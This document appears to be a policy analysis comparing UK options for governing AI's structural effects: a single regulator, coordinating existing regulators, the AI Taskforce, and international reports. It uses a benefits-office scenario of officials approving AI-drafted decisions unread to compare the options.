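Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, compares AI to medicines. She told three regulators that pharmaceuticals are also big business and can do both enormous good and a lot of damage, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from 4 February. She said no developed country would dream of managing without a medicines regulator.

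The comparison with medicines regulators is especially relevant to structural risks because these regulators also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. A doctor who sees one patient with an unusual rash learns little, but a regulator with 500 such reports may find a pattern. Similarly, a central AI body could notice that benefits offices in many towns were making the same mistake.

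Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single independent regulator in its report of 14 September 2026. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* describes a statutory body that would monitor AI harms and risks and be the central point of contact for people with concerns. The regulator would also test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance and order unacceptable systems off the market, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It could order remedies for individuals without making them pay prohibitive costs. AISI would remain separate, but developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to it.

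Others want something similar. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports that the campaigners Open Rights Group called for a watchdog accountable to Parliament, with power to block uses of AI. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, complains that several regulators without expertise in AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all".

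The committee's proposal best fits the risk of gradual loss of oversight. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the AI's output.

The proposal is less suited to the other effects. The committee's report focuses on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and most of the proposed powers apply to one company or one system at a time. Like the EU AI Office's power to recall a model, they would do little about a fall in hiring across thousands of firms. Parliament could partly fix this by explicitly including structural effects in the regulator's duty to monitor AI harms.

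Critics doubt that one regulator could understand every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator could impose the same rules on very different uses and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and law. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, the Tony Blair Institute also opposes a new cross-sector regulator in its report, partly because Britain could fall behind while setting it up.

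The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply to the committee and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* reported that, when the committee's report came out, a government spokesperson had said Britain hosts the best-resourced AI security institute in the world. That statement doesn't address the complaint that officials approve decisions without reading them.

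### Coordinating existing regulators

A central body could instead coordinate regulators and let them keep their powers. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom would want any such body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life proposed giving the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, independent legal status and a role in supporting regulators, as Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”* reported. Ministers never gave the centre that status, and in 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* later proposed a statutory national centre to convene regulators and fill gaps between their remits.

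Four regulators already cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They cover data protection, competition, finance and communications, so no member has general responsibility for employment. The forum also cannot order its members to do anything.

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which began in July 2026, has more political weight. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, and Narayan, who leads the taskforce, attends cabinet. AISI now sits under the same new office at the centre of government, according to *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (Markson, 2026).

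But the taskforce exists mainly to spread AI. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking "growth and prosperity across the country". The taskforce will direct the government's AI strategy and encourage adoption across the public sector. The document doesn't mention job losses, dependence, concentrated power or human oversight. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few details of the remit, and no fuller terms of reference appear in the public record.

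Ministers want the taskforce to learn from the Vaccines Taskforce, which Vallance also led during the pandemic. Its job was to secure vaccines, while the medicines regulator separately judged whether they were safe. By the same logic, the people who put AI into benefits offices should not be the only ones checking whether officials still read the files. If another body found a problem, the taskforce could still help by getting several departments to respond at once.

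### Leaving the effects to existing agencies

The best-known argument for relying on ordinary institutions is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to unfold over decades because organisations change more slowly than models improve. They take structural effects seriously, including job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power. But if they are right about the pace, existing agencies have time to adapt. Factory inspectors, employment ministries and city planners each dealt with part of electricity's effect on society, so no country needed a single regulator for all of it.

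British ministers take a similar view. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan defended this approach on 25 February 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), describing AI as a general-purpose way of analysing data, much closer to the internet than to a medicine. Most regulators therefore check compliance after release, while AISI helps the government understand some models beforehand.

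At least 13 British regulators have remits related to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They know their sectors and already have legal powers, and Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee that AI "is not one thing" and that the government should first fund existing regulators properly. Her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut over ten years.

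Stephenson also accepted that coverage is uneven, with healthcare well regulated but social security less so. She cited the tax authority's attempt to find parents who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the parents had not permanently left. Some had come home over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, so the travel data did not show their return. According to UK Parliament, another witness told MPs that education regulators have no explicit responsibility for how schools use technology.

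The committee asked Breeze whether there were gaps between the remits of the three regulators at the hearing. He said none immediately came to mind, although new products can raise borderline cases. His answer is reasonable for harm that a product does to a person, but no regulator would normally investigate an employer for recruiting fewer trainees, because doing so breaks no rule.

In 2023 MPs on the Commons science committee asked the government to analyse such gaps. In 2024 the committee supported working through existing regulators but said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if those regulators lacked powers, according to Wired-Gov. Ministers have since acted on one gap by seeking powers over chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not cover. Narayan said bereaved parents' accounts of online harm had helped persuade him to move fast. Ministers are unlikely to hear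 similar accounts of a profession's slow loss of skill.

Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate the speed of change. The writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in 2025 that people were already adopting AI quickly and that AI could accelerate its own development. Agencies that expected to have decades might then have only a few years. Later that year, writers from both sides agreed in a joint article that governments need more capacity to track AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had also supported monitoring how people use it. Governments could therefore have one body measure AI's effects and still leave the response to many agencies.

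### How far international reports can help

International expert reviews do some of this measurement. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses effects on employment, including signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. Under risks to human autonomy, it covers weaker critical thinking and people's tendency to trust automated advice too much, which are relevant to both dependence and oversight. The 2025 edition also had a section on market concentration.

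The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They must produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't tell governments what to do.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and describes itself as "not a policy document". The new edition makes societal resilience a main area of research, but mostly means preparing for misuse and failures. Its summary doesn't discuss job losses or concentrated power. It covers AI agents in the economy in terms of how to make them reliable enough for companies to adopt.

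The Singapore Consensus is more useful on dependence and oversight. It recommends trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, with a gradual release like a new drug's. It also warns that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which could leave human operators unable to understand the supervision.

These groups can help countries agree on definitions, so that British and French figures for unread decisions would be comparable. A single government would also find it harder to suppress their conclusions. But the groups rely on others' studies and cannot demand Britain's payroll records or a benefits office's logs. If nobody has measured how long officials spend on each case, a panel can only report that evidence is missing, which a minister may mistake for a sign that there is no problem. Governments also don't have to act on a panel's findings.

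Narayan told the committee that discussion at the 2026 AI summit in India had moved away from long-term questions about transforming the economy and towards harms people experience now, such as risks to children. He welcomed the change, but it could draw attention away from slow effects.

### One scenario under each proposal

Suppose 20 officials in a benefits office decide 10,000 claims a year, or 500 each. The office brings in AI to draft every decision, stops recruiting trainees and shrinks to 12 officials. Local employers also hire fewer juniors, so more young people need support and claims rise to 12,000. Each official now has 1,000 claims a year, and many approve the drafts without reading them. The software treats a missing work history as a sign of fraud, so it wrongly refuses many people who have never had a job.

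Falling recruitment increases the officials' workload and leaves them less time to check. It also means no trainees are learning to recognise the error.

| Arrangement | Who would notice? | Who would report it? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow testing institutes | AIEI might notice the fall in hiring; nobody would be looking for unread approvals | AIEI, if it chose to | Ministers, on hiring |
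| Wider AISI remit | AISI, if the office and employers shared their records | AISI, if it chose to | Ministers |
| Specialist institutes | AIEI for hiring, and a new oversight institute for approvals | Each institute on its own subject | Ministers in several departments |
| Single regulator | The regulator, after complaints or an inspection | The regulator, if the law required it | The regulator, on the software and the refusals |
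| AI Taskforce as coordinator | Probably nobody in the taskforce, unless another body told it | The taskforce, privately to the prime minister | The taskforce, through departments |
| Existing agencies | Statisticians for youth employment; the data protection regulator or tribunals for refusals | Each agency for its own purposes | The data protection regulator and courts, on refusals; ministers, on hiring |

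The single regulator would help the claimants most, because it could connect complaints from several towns and order offices to stop using the software. But changing the software at benefits offices would not lead local employers to start hiring juniors again.

Specialist institutes would probably understand each half of the problem best, but they would need to combine their records to discover that the people the office refused were often those who could not find a first job. Otherwise, a charity that advises young people might notice the connection before any public body did.

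The government's planned rules on reporting AI incidents might not help much. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Narayan announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover serious incidents and near misses. But an official who approves a file without reading it is unlikely to recognise that as a serious incident or a near miss.

### Factual disagreements between the positions

Supporters of a wider AISI assume that capability tests give useful warning of social effects. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates when models could first do certain tasks with later hiring in jobs that involve those tasks. If hiring usually fell within a year or two, AISI's early access to models would be valuable to economists. If there was no clear pattern, AISI would be less useful to them than payroll data.

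People also disagree about whether developers would stop cooperating with AISI if it did social research. The four developers that signed AIEI's joint statement accept some scrutiny of AI's effects on jobs. This is only weak evidence that developers would keep cooperating with AISI, because AIEI doesn't test unreleased models and had published no unwelcome findings by the end of November 2026.

The argument over a single regulator depends partly on whether existing agencies lack powers or money. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". It is also gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. Using those powers on several large public offices where AI drafts decisions would be a good test. If the regulator found officials approving drafts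 without reading them and stopped the practice, that would strengthen the case for funding existing agencies first. If it had enough staff to investigate but still could not intervene, that would strengthen the committee's case for new powers.

The choice between specialist institutes and one central body depends on how strongly AI's effects influence one another. If falling recruitment mostly affects wages, a labour institute can study it alone. But if it also leaves offices without people who can check AI, someone needs to study both effects together. Linked records on hiring, skills and errors could show how often this happens.

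The pace of change affects all of these choices. A country with decades to adapt could improve its statistics, see which agencies fail and then create new ones. If it had only a few years, it might have to give the job to an imperfect existing body at once, because it would take time to pass legislation for a new regulator, recruit staff and make the first measurements.
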